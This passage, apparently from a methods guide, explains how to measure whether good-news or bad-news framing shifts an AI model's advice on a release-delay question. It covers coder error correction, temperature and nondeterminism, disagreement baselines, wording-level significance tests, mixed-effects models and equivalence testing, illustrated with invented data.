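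Frias attributes the problem to the way people write, since reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best models told them apart fairly well, so the scores reflect meaning as well as wording. Frias's sets of texts were small, and Baral did not test paraphrases for comparison. The weakness still matters for the delay question, where "the regulator should require a delay" and "the regulator should not require a delay" differ by one word. Similarity scores work better as a supplement to coding, for instance to find answers that recommend the same thing for different reasons.

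### How coding mistakes distort the gap

Whoever codes the answers, a person or a model, will get some wrong. Let p be the true recommendation rate for delay, h the share of delay answers that the coder labels correctly, and k the share of all other answers that the coder labels correctly. The measured rate combines the delay answers that the coder catches with the others that the coder mistakes for delay:

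measured rate = h × p + (1 − k) × (1 − p)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for models that grade other models' answers. Two cases show how it affects a framing test.

| Case | Frame | True rate | Correct on delay answers (h) | Correct on others (k) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy in both frames | Good news | 55% | 90% | 90% | 54% |
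| | Bad news | 70% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Different accuracy | Good news | 60% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| | Bad news | 60% | 95% | 85% | 63% |

When the coder is equally accurate in both frames, coding mistakes bring the two measured rates closer together. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by h + k − 1, where h is the share of answers with the recommendation that are coded correctly and k is the share of answers without it that are coded correctly. Here the multiplier is 0.8, so a true gap of 15 points is measured as 12. A real effect becomes harder to detect but keeps its direction.

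Unequal accuracy is more dangerous because it creates a 5-point gap where none exists. It could easily arise if answers to the bad-news prompt repeat the phrase "a serious fault" and the coder mistakes a worried tone for a recommendation to delay. The coder would then correctly label more of the answers that recommend delay, but also mislabel more of the others. Collecting more answers would only make the false gap look more certain.

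Lee and colleagues correct for coding error by having people label a sample, estimating h and k from it, and running the formula backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + k − 1) / (h + k − 1)

With h and k at 90%, the correction turns the measured 54% and 66% back into 55% and 70%. Each frame needs its own h and k. If a tester applied the good-news values to both frames in the second case, the corrected rates would be 60% and about 66%, and the false gap would grow from 5 points to about 6.

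Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judging models were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge accuracy figures put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, depending on the judge. The framing test makes the same kind of comparison, but between two frames instead of two models.

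Corrections also fail when people have labelled too few answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a film catalogue had only three human labels of one kind, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

### Checking the coder

The first safeguard is to hide the frame from the coder, who should see the answers without their prompts, with both frames mixed together in random order. Answers often quote the prompt, so the tester should also mask phrases such as "a serious fault in 20%" if the recommendation is still clear without them. The three people who rated answers for Zhang and colleagues did not know which frame or model had produced each one.

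People should then code a sample from each frame without seeing the model's labels. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the judging model's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls people towards it. The sample also has to be large enough. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of Gemini's labels by hand and all 100 were right, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. A check of 50 delay answers from each frame could easily miss a difference between 90% accuracy in one frame and 95% in the other, because the standard errors are about 4 and 3 points. If a test has only 200 answers, people can code all of them.

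The report should state how often the coders agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. If two coders each label 60% of answers "delay" at random, they agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If coders who each use "delay" 60% of the time agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. The tester should calculate agreement separately for each frame, since an overall figure can hide a coder's lower reliability on one of them.

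### The coding prompt has wordings too

A language model that codes answers also responds to a prompt, so its verdicts may change when the tester rewords the instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five judging models on 12 datasets. They took established judging prompts and wrote four paraphrases of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend".

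Agreement here is measured with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to more than two sets of labels. With the temperature close to zero, five runs of an identical prompt agreed almost perfectly, at 0.89. Across paraphrases, the main reported figure was 0.24, although the figures broken down by task and model average 0.40. Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. Raising the temperature to 0.7 cut the models' agreement on an identical prompt to 0.39, which is a good reason to keep the coding model's temperature low.

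The paraphrases sometimes changed overall conclusions as well as single verdicts. When the judging models graded factual answers from four other models, ranking positions changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts, though on one set of dialogues the ranking never changed. Most of these tasks asked for a judgment of quality, which leaves more room for interpretation than deciding whether an answer recommends a delay. Taubenfeld and colleagues' perfect score on 100 answers suggests that matching an answer to one of two clearly opposed actions is easier, but a tester cannot know whether that holds for a new question without checking. The choice of judging model can matter too. It accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026).

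Subasic and colleagues address this by running all five prompts and keeping a verdict only when more than half of them give it. On three datasets with human scores, the resulting verdicts had correlations with those scores of 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompt. Some of the gain may come from leaving out the hard cases. Some may also come from judging each answer five times, which the researchers did not check by running one prompt five times. In a framing test, discarding disputed answers would be a mistake, because ambiguous answers may be more common in one frame than in the other. The tester should send the disputed answers to a human coder who doesn't know the frame.

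## Measuring how much the advice varies when the prompt stays the same

Once a tester can code answers reliably, the next step is to send each prompt many times and count how often the recommendation changes. Repeats are needed even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, because the answers are still not fully repeatable. Some testers use that setting to avoid repeats, but it can also drastically change the measured gap between frames, and many current models no longer accept it.

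### What temperature does to the gap between frames

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all possible words)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. A lower T stretches the differences between scores, so the program picks the most likely word more often. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program takes the word with the highest score.

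Suppose the model answers the delay question with a single word, either "delay" or "release". Dividing one word's probability by the other's cancels the sum and leaves the odds of "delay":

odds of "delay" = exp((score of "delay" − score of "release") / T)

Halving T doubles the exponent, which squares the odds. A good-news wording with a recommendation rate of 55% at T = 1 has odds of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. At T = 0.5, the odds become 1.22 squared, or about 1.49, giving a rate of 1.49 / 2.49, or 60%. For a bad-news wording with a rate of 70% at T = 1, the odds go from 2.33 to 5.44 and the rate rises to 84%. The table continues the calculation and adds a second pair of wordings, with rates of 45% and 55%.

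| Temperature | First pair: good news, bad news | Gap | Second pair: good news, bad news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55%, 70% | 15 points | 45%, 55% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 60%, 84% | about 25 points | 40%, 60% | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 73%, 99% | about 25 points | 27%, 73% | 46 points |
| 0 | 100%, 100% | none | 0%, 100% | 100 points |

At T = 0, the test shows only whether the probability of "delay" is above or below 50% for each prompt. In the first pair, "delay" is more likely under both frames, so a 15-point difference doesn't show up. In the second pair, the probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%, so a smaller difference looks like a complete reversal.

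Averaging over several wordings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the counts in the invented data were exact rates at T = 1, a model that answers in one word would, at T = 0, recommend the delay for three of the five good-news wordings and four of the five bad-news ones, a gap of 20 points instead of 15. The gap at T = 0 depends heavily on the wordings with rates near 50%. If the third good-news wording had a rate of 55% instead of 45%, the gap at T = 1 would shrink only from 15 points to 13, but the gap at T = 0 would fall from 20 points to zero.

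Written advice does not follow this arithmetic exactly, because temperature acts on each word in turn and the recommendation depends on hundreds of words. Suppose the model opens with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30% and "Probably" 30%. "Yes" always leads to advice for the delay, and the other two always lead to advice against it ("Probably not, because..."). At T = 1, the model recommends the delay in 40% of answers. The one-word arithmetic predicts that this rate will fall to 31% at T = 0.5 and 0% at T = 0, but it rises to 47% and then 100% because "Yes" is the most likely opening. A test at T = 0 would therefore show only advice for the delay, even though most answers at T = 1 advise against it.

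A tester therefore cannot use a gap measured at one temperature to calculate the gap at another. For the same reason, published tests that compare rewordings at T = 0 with repeats at T = 1 measure two different quantities.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

If a model always chooses the most likely word, identical prompts should produce identical answers. They often do not, because of how computers round numbers. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, if it adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

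Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring word, the same prompt can get different answers. Thinking Machines, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this happens mainly because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number it handles at once depends on traffic. That number affects how the chip splits up its long sums, and so how it rounds them. The tiny shift in the scores usually makes no difference, but when two words are almost tied, it can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. A common explanation is that the many processors on a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time. Thinking Machines argued that this is not the main cause, since a graphics chip that repeats the same large multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

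To see how often this happens, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). After that, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that the rounding no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

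The first difference between those texts would not matter to anyone seeking advice, and the company counted distinct texts, not distinct conclusions. The effect on a recommendation could be larger for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, because a different word early in the chain can change the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives some evidence of this.

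For that study, researchers ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set to always choose the most likely word, and changed only the number of requests processed together and the number and type of chips. Its accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. These are the largest differences they found, in one small model, and they varied the hardware deliberately. But a tester who uses a commercial service can't see which chips handled each request, so the same factors may change the answers without the tester knowing.

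Only someone who runs the model on their own machines can fix the rounding, and the fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. The fix also would not help much with a framing test, because a thousand identical answers at temperature zero contain no more information about the recommendation rate than one.

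### What testers can still control

Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic says a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. Developers can turn off reasoning at most settings in Claude Opus 5, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. They can't turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2 either.

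In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature settings from any request in which the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so a tester cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning.

Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature settings for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, saying the model "manages its own sampling". For Gemini 4, it also tells them to stop asking for several answers in one request, so a tester who wants 20 answers has to send 20 requests. Reasoning is on by default, but according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a model may answer some requests without it. So two answers to the same prompt can differ because the model reasoned before giving only one of them.

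For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores the temperature in the request and returns an answer without an error, though it plans to return an error in future model generations. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers. Without an error, a tester could easily report results "at temperature zero" that came from the default setting. In the Feynman experiment, 1,000 answers at temperature zero matched for their first 102 tokens, so if 20 answers already differ in the opening sentence, the service has probably ignored the setting.

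Some services also accept a *seed*, a starting number for the random draws, so that a repeated request makes the same draws. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the model makes a "best effort" to repeat its response, but this isn't guaranteed. Even if a seed worked perfectly, it would only reproduce one of the model's possible responses, and the tester needs many of them to measure how much the advice varies.

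Google also suggests that developers who want more consistent answers write explicit rules into the model's instructions. That makes sense for a product but not for a framing test, because a rule such as "recommend a delay whenever testers found serious faults in more than 10% of models" would make the advice on the delay question very steady by settling it in advance.

If the model that codes the answers does not accept a low temperature, the tester should have it code a sample of them twice and report how often its labels changed.

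### Why the probabilities of the options are not enough

Reading the probabilities of "delay" and "release" from a single call, as Montero-Porras and colleagues did with numbers, fails when the model reasons first. The probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning that came before it, and the reasoning is itself a random draw. The recommendation rate is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might have written:

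rate = sum over all chains of (probability of the chain × probability of "delay" after that chain)

Suppose 55% of the reasoning chains favour the delay, and the final word is "delay" with a probability of 99% after those chains and 1% after the others. The recommendation rate is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 55%. A single call would show either 99% or 1%, so the tester would think the model was almost certain. To recover the 55%, the tester would have to average the results of many full calls, which is nearly as much work as counting the recommendations. The option of reading word probabilities is also disappearing, since OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6 rule out requesting them when the model reasons.

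### Collecting the repeated answers

The test should use the same settings that users will have. For a finished product, those are the product's own settings, including any temperature setting. Ordinary users of a chat app usually can't change the temperature, so the developer's defaults are the closest match, although the app may add its own instructions to the prompt. Reasoning effort also matters. Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a tester who repeats an old test on the newer model without specifying the effort changes both the model and the effort.

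The tester should start a new conversation for each answer so that the model can't see its earlier advice. They should also turn off any caching that returns a stored answer when a prompt is repeated, because it would hide variation in the model's advice.

The order of the calls matters because the model can change during the test. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Suppose a tester had collected all the answers to the good-news prompt on 7 October and all the answers to the bad-news prompt on 9 October. If, under either frame, the older model recommended the delay in 55% of answers and the newer one in 70%, the test would show a 15-point gap even though the framing had no effect.

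*Interleaving* the frames prevents this. For the delay question, the tester sends each of the ten wordings once, in random order, and then repeats the round 20 times with a new order each time. If the model changes halfway through, both frames get half their answers from each version, and both have a rate of about 63%. Interleaving also protects against slower changes, such as differences in server traffic between day and night.

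The tester should also record the date and time of every call, the model name in the request, the model name returned with the answer, and the reasoning setting. If the rates shift partway through, the tester can use these records to analyse the two periods separately. A fixed model name is better than one that always points to the newest model, but it may not include a date. OpenAI offers *snapshots*, which lock in one version of a model, but the only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is the model's plain, undated name.

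When a safety filter stops a request to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's system returns a response marked as a refusal, not an error, so a program that doesn't check for the mark could store it as an ordinary answer. The tester should count these refusals. Developers can also choose to have another model answer refused requests, but the tester should leave this option off. If one frame set off the filter more often, more of its answers would come from the substitute model, and the test would compare models as well as frames.

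### Calculating same-prompt disagreement

Once the answers are coded, the tester compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the pairs that recommend different things. Twenty answers form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. For the fifth good-news wording, 11 answers recommend the delay and 9 do not, so 11 × 9 = 99 of the 190 pairs disagree, or 52%. The table gives the number of disagreeing pairs for every wording in the invented data.

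| Frame | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 75 | 84 | 99 | 64 | 99 | 421 of 950 (44%) |
| Bad news | 36 | 99 | 64 | 99 | 64 | 362 of 950 (38%) |

Over all ten wordings, 783 of 1,900 pairs disagree, so the same-prompt disagreement is about 41%. Someone who asked the model the delay question twice in the same words would get different recommendations about four times in ten. Disagreement is lower under the bad-news framing because more of those wordings have rates far from 50%.

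Putting the observed shares into the formula 2p(1 − p) gives 39% instead. The formula works for true rates, but with observed shares it also compares each answer with itself, which always counts as agreement. The error is small with 20 answers per prompt, but with three the formula would on average give only two-thirds of the correct figure, making a model look much more consistent than it is.

A more serious mistake is to pool the wordings before calculating disagreement. Treating the 100 answers in each frame as answers to one prompt gives a disagreement of about 46%, which is too high a baseline because it counts differences between wordings as sampling noise. A real effect of wording would then be harder to see. Likewise, if ten of the 20 answers to a wording came from each order of the options, the calculation should use only the 90 pairs in which both answers came from the same order.

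The method also works with more than two categories. If 10 of 20 answers recommend the delay, 6 recommend release and 4 make no clear recommendation, then 45 + 15 + 6 = 66 of the 190 pairs agree and the other 124, or 65%, disagree. Sorting the same answers into "delay" and "not delay" lowers the disagreement to 53%, because answers that recommend release then count as agreeing with those that make no clear recommendation. The tester has to report which categories were used and use the same ones in every comparison with the baseline.

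Advice can vary even when none of the sampled answers disagree. If all 20 answers to a prompt recommend the delay, the 95% score interval for the recommendation rate extends down to 84%. At that rate, two answers to the same prompt would disagree 27% of the time.

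## Testing whether the frame moved the advice

In the invented data, the model recommended the delay in 55 of 100 answers under good news and in 70 of 100 under bad news. Three common tests of this 15-point gap give p-values of 0.03, 0.28 and 0.33. Most researchers would count the first as evidence of a framing effect, but not the other two. All three are calculated correctly, but they allow for different kinds of chance, and only the second and third allow for the tester's choice of wordings.

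### What a p-value measures

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. To calculate it, the tester first states what "no effect" means, which is called the *null hypothesis*. For the delay question, the null hypothesis might be that good news and bad news lead to the same recommendation rate. The tester then calculates how often chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more in either direction if that were true. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05.

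A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% probability that framing has no effect. If a tester tries 100 prompt changes that don't affect the advice, about five will still produce p-values below 0.05, and all five will be false alarms. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because even a one-point gap becomes significant with enough answers. According to *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a p-value above 0.05 shows only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. There may still be an effect that the test was too small to detect.

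### Three tests of the same gap

The simplest test pools the answers and ignores which wording produced each one. If framing made no difference, both frames would share one recommendation rate, and the best estimate of it is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. The standard error of the gap between two groups of 100 answers is then

square root of [0.625 × 0.375 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.068

The observed gap is 0.15 / 0.068 = 2.19 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

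In the second test, each wording's rate counts as one observation. The five good-news rates are 25%, 70%, 45%, 80% and 55%, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points. The five bad-news rates are 90%, 45%, 80%, 55% and 80%, with a standard deviation of 19.0 points. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is

square root of (0.215² / 5 + 0.190² / 5) = 0.128

The gap is now only 1.17 standard errors from zero. The tester estimates the spread from only ten rates, so the comparison uses the t distribution, which allows for larger deviations than the normal curve when there are few observations. With 8 degrees of freedom (ten rates minus the two averages calculated from them), p is about 0.28. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −15 to +45 points.

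The third test, a *permutation test*, uses no formula for the spread. If the frame makes no difference, the labels "good news" and "bad news" are arbitrary, and any five of the ten wordings could have carried the first label. The tester calculates the gap for each of the 252 ways to choose five wordings out of ten, then counts the splits whose gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the real gap of 15 points. There are 82, including the real split, so p = 82 / 252, or 0.33.

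These calculations treat the ten wordings as separate texts. If the tester fills five shared templates with each frame, the two versions of each template form a pair, and the test should use the five differences within pairs. Template effects then cancel, which can make a real framing effect much easier to detect. In the permutation version, the tester swaps the frame labels within each template. Five templates allow only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 arrangements, so even the most extreme result gives p = 2 / 32, or 0.06, and the test cannot reach 0.05 however large the effect is.

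### Ten sentences or two frames

In the pooled test, chance means only the variation in the model's answers to the same texts. A p-value of 0.03 is evidence that the gap between these five good-news and five bad-news texts would remain if the tester collected more answers to them. In the other two tests, chance also includes the choice of texts. Their p-values show that a tester who wrote ten new sentences could easily find a 15-point gap even if framing had no effect.

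The pooled test therefore supports the claim that the model recommended delay more often after the five bad-news sentences than after the other five, but not the general claim that bad news makes the model recommend delay.

Confusing the two claims is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Clark, summarizing his 1973 paper on it in Stanford University's *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that the problem is so general because no experiment can include all of a language's possible sentences, so the sentences it uses are nearly always a sample.

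Suppose framing had no effect and wordings varied as much as the ten in the invented data. The pooled test would count any gap above 13.4 points (1.96 × 0.068) as significant. But the true standard error would be about 12.8 points, so chance differences between the wordings would produce a gap that large in about 30% of tests instead of 5%. Collecting more answers to each wording would make this worse. With 1,000 answers each, the pooled standard error would shrink to about 1 point while the differences between wordings stayed the same, and more than 85% of tests would find an effect that didn't exist.

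Simulations from psychology show the same pattern. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the false-alarm rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated experiments in which people respond to sets of stimuli, such as words or faces. When the stimuli varied moderately, allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 people and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli. In a framing test, repeated answers correspond to the people and wordings to the stimuli, so the riskiest design is one that collects many answers to a few wordings.

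The main reply to Clark is that the items in an experiment are not always a sample. Suppose a government website puts the delay question to a model using only these ten texts. The regulator who runs the website only needs to know whether these good-news texts and bad-news texts lead to different advice, so pooling is right. Pooling is slightly cautious, because it counts differences between the wordings as noise. If the tester calculates the noise separately for each wording, the standard error falls from 6.8 points to about 6.3 and the p-value from 0.03 to about 0.02.

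Westfall and colleagues point out that the standard analysis is correct when every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli. In a framing test, a tester who writes 100 wordings per frame and collects one answer to each can therefore also pool the answers, because the variation between answers already includes the variation between wordings.

Allowing for differences between wordings can also make a test miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found that the corrected tests used after Clark's paper were very conservative when the items varied little. A tester who cannot tell in advance how much wordings vary is still better off allowing for that variation when the conclusion is about frames in general. *The generalizability crisis* argues that ignoring such variation leads psychologists to general claims with no meaningful connection to the statistics behind them. The tester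 should decide which of the two claims to make before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the one with the smaller p-value.

### Mixed-effects models

The test on ten rates suits one question with the same number of answers to every wording. A larger test may include several scenarios, lose some answers to refusals, or reuse templates across many scenarios. A *mixed-effects logistic regression* can account for all of this in one analysis. Clark's solution was to run one analysis by participants and another by items, then combine them. Baayen, Davidson and Bates recommend mixed-effects models instead, partly because these models handle missing data and yes-or-no results better.

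The model works with the logarithm of the odds of a recommendation, because a probability cannot go below 0% or above 100% but log-odds can take any value. If p is the recommendation rate for delay, then for each answer

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d × B + w + s + g × B

B is 0 under good news and 1 under bad news. The number a sets the general level, and d is the average shift that bad news causes. The other terms adjust for the particular wording (w), the particular scenario (s), and how far the effect of bad news in that scenario differs from the average (g). If the adjustments are zero and a is 0.20, the rate under good news is 55%. If d is 0.65, the total under bad news is 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85, which corresponds to a rate of 70%.

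The frame is a *fixed effect*, because the tester wants to compare these two frames in particular. Wording and scenario are *random effects*, because the ones tested stand for many others the tester could have used. In the model, the adjustments for a random effect follow a bell curve around zero, and fitting the model estimates the curve's width. All 20 answers to a wording share the same w, so they do not count as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the frame. The more the wordings vary, the larger the standard error of d.

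Whether a factor is treated as fixed or random depends on what the researchers want to know, so the same factor can be treated differently in different studies. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested how formatting affects models that answer questions about images, so it treated features such as the labels on the answer options as fixed effects. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt a random adjustment to account for repeated answers to it. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), in which models answered the same yes-or-no questions about each of 200 papers, treated the models and questions as fixed and the papers as random.

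The analysis needs the term g × B, which is easy to leave out, as well as a random adjustment for each scenario's general level. Suppose bad news raises the rate for delay by 40 points in one scenario and lowers it by 10 in another. The average effect is an increase of 15 points, but the effect in a third scenario could go either way. Without g, the analysis assumes that the effect is the same in every scenario, so thousands of answers would make those 15 points look almost certain. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) argue that an analysis should include such a term, where possible, for every effect of interest when the same people or items appear in more than one condition. By the same rule, if a template appears in both frames, the effect of the frame should be free to vary between templates. The delay data have only one scenario, so s and g drop out, and the conclusion covers other wordings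 of the delay question but not other questions.

Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice between a fixed set of texts and a wider population. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the test. In a framing test, benchmark accuracy corresponds to the gap between the two frames in these ten texts, and generalized accuracy corresponds to the gap over all the wordings that could express the frames.

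*NIST's New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares methods for estimating each kind of accuracy for 22 models. The simplest method averages over questions and calculates the standard error from the spread between them, much like the test on ten wording rates. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not over the wider set of questions, just as the delay data give p-values of 0.03 and 0.28.

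Mixed-effects models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but they rely on more assumptions. They also separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. In NIST's example, AI models averaged about 83% on a pair of tasks. They answered each question more consistently on word problems about tables than on logic problems, but their performance varied more between questions.

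You can split the variation in the delay data in a similar way without special software. Within each frame, the rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Sampling noise in 20 answers would alone produce about 10 points. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add, so noise accounts for about a quarter of the total variance and wording for the rest. Differences between the wordings themselves have a standard deviation of about 18 points.

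The framing effect is a difference between recommendation rates, and the same d in the mixed model can produce different effects depending on the starting rate. A d of 0.65 raises a rate of 55% to 70%, but 20% only to 32% and 90% only to 95%. The tester should therefore use the fitted model to predict the rate in each frame, averaged over wordings and scenarios, and report the difference in percentage points.

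The method can also work poorly on small tests. Baayen, Davidson and Bates use an example with three people responding to three words. Their fitted model included a perfect correlation, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had too many parts for the data, so they simplified it. Ten wordings are enough to fit a simple model, but not to estimate the spread between wordings precisely. Some software calculates p-values as if the estimated spread were exact, which makes them too small. For a small test, the t-test on wording rates or the permutation test is safer. Neither method can make a poor set of wordings representative. If one tester wrote all ten sentences in the same style, the results apply only to sentences in that style.

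### Testing for no effect

A company that wants to show that framing does not affect its model's advice cannot rely on a large p-value, because a test with very few answers almost always gives one. Lakens searched one psychology journal for the phrase "no effect" and found it in 108 articles, almost all of which based that conclusion on a result that was not statistically significant.

A test can show that an effect is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. In an *equivalence test*, the tester chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With a margin of 10 points either way, there are four possible results.

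| Interval for the gap, in points | Includes zero? | Entirely between −10 and +10? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 6 | yes | yes | No effect large enough to matter |
| 2 to 8 | no | yes | An effect, but too small to matter |
| 4 to 26 | no | no | An effect, possibly large enough to matter |
| −15 to 45 | yes | no | Inconclusive |

The last row shows the delay data. After bad news, the model may recommend delay much more often, about as often, or even somewhat less often. "Inconclusive" is a valid verdict. It means the tester needs more evidence, here mainly from more wordings.

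The test usually uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because it consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One checks whether the data rule out an effect of −10 points or lower, and the other whether they rule out an effect of +10 or higher. For the delay data, the 90% interval runs from about −9 to +39 points, so the data just rule out a fall of 10 points or more (p about 0.04), but not a rise of 10 points or more. Requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the margin is stricter, and the delay data fail that version too. Chandramouli and Gernand adopted the stricter version with a 10-point margin.

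The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because the margin can decide the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalysed experiments that included AI advice to jurors, and found two effects of source authority that were not statistically significant. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the first effect passed the equivalence test (p = 0.003) and the second was inconclusive (p = 0.051). Both would have passed with a margin of 0.25 and failed with a margin of 0.10.

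Ideally, the margin reflects how large a difference must be to have consequences that matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* uses the example of patients rating their back pain on a 100-millimetre line. They start to report feeling "slightly better" when their rating improves by about 9 millimetres, so a smaller treatment effect may not matter to them. For the delay question, a 10-point gap means 10 more of every 100 regulators would receive advice to delay after reading the bad-news version. For advice on surgery, a 10-point margin might be too wide.

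When nothing else determines the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect. This is a poor rule for a small framing test. With ten wordings that vary as much as these, an effect must be about 41 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 90% interval of −9 to +39 would fit inside a margin of 41, so the tester would declare that framing makes no meaningful difference, even though the data are compatible with a 39-point shift.

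### Comparing free text without categories

All these tests need coded answers. *Distribution-based perturbation analysis*, or DBPA, is a test for a change in written answers that nobody has sorted into categories. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe it as a four-step procedure for comparing an original prompt with an altered one:

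1. Collect the same number of answers to each prompt, for example 20 to the original and 20 to the altered one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and score how similar two answers are by comparing their lists. Score every pair of answers to the original prompt, which gives 190 scores, and every pair with one answer from each prompt, which gives 400.
3. Measure how much the two sets of scores differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has a fixed upper limit.
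4. Mix all 40 answers together, split them at random into two groups of 20, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this many times to see how large the difference usually is when the groups mean nothing.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of random splits)

If 29 of 999 random splits match or beat the real difference, p = 30 / 1,000, or 0.03.

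In the fourth step, the tester shuffles the answers rather than the similarity scores because the scores are not independent. Each answer appears in many pairs, so one unusual answer lowers dozens of scores at once. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that shuffled the scores. The 2025 version replaced this because the dependence between scores could make the p-value invalid.

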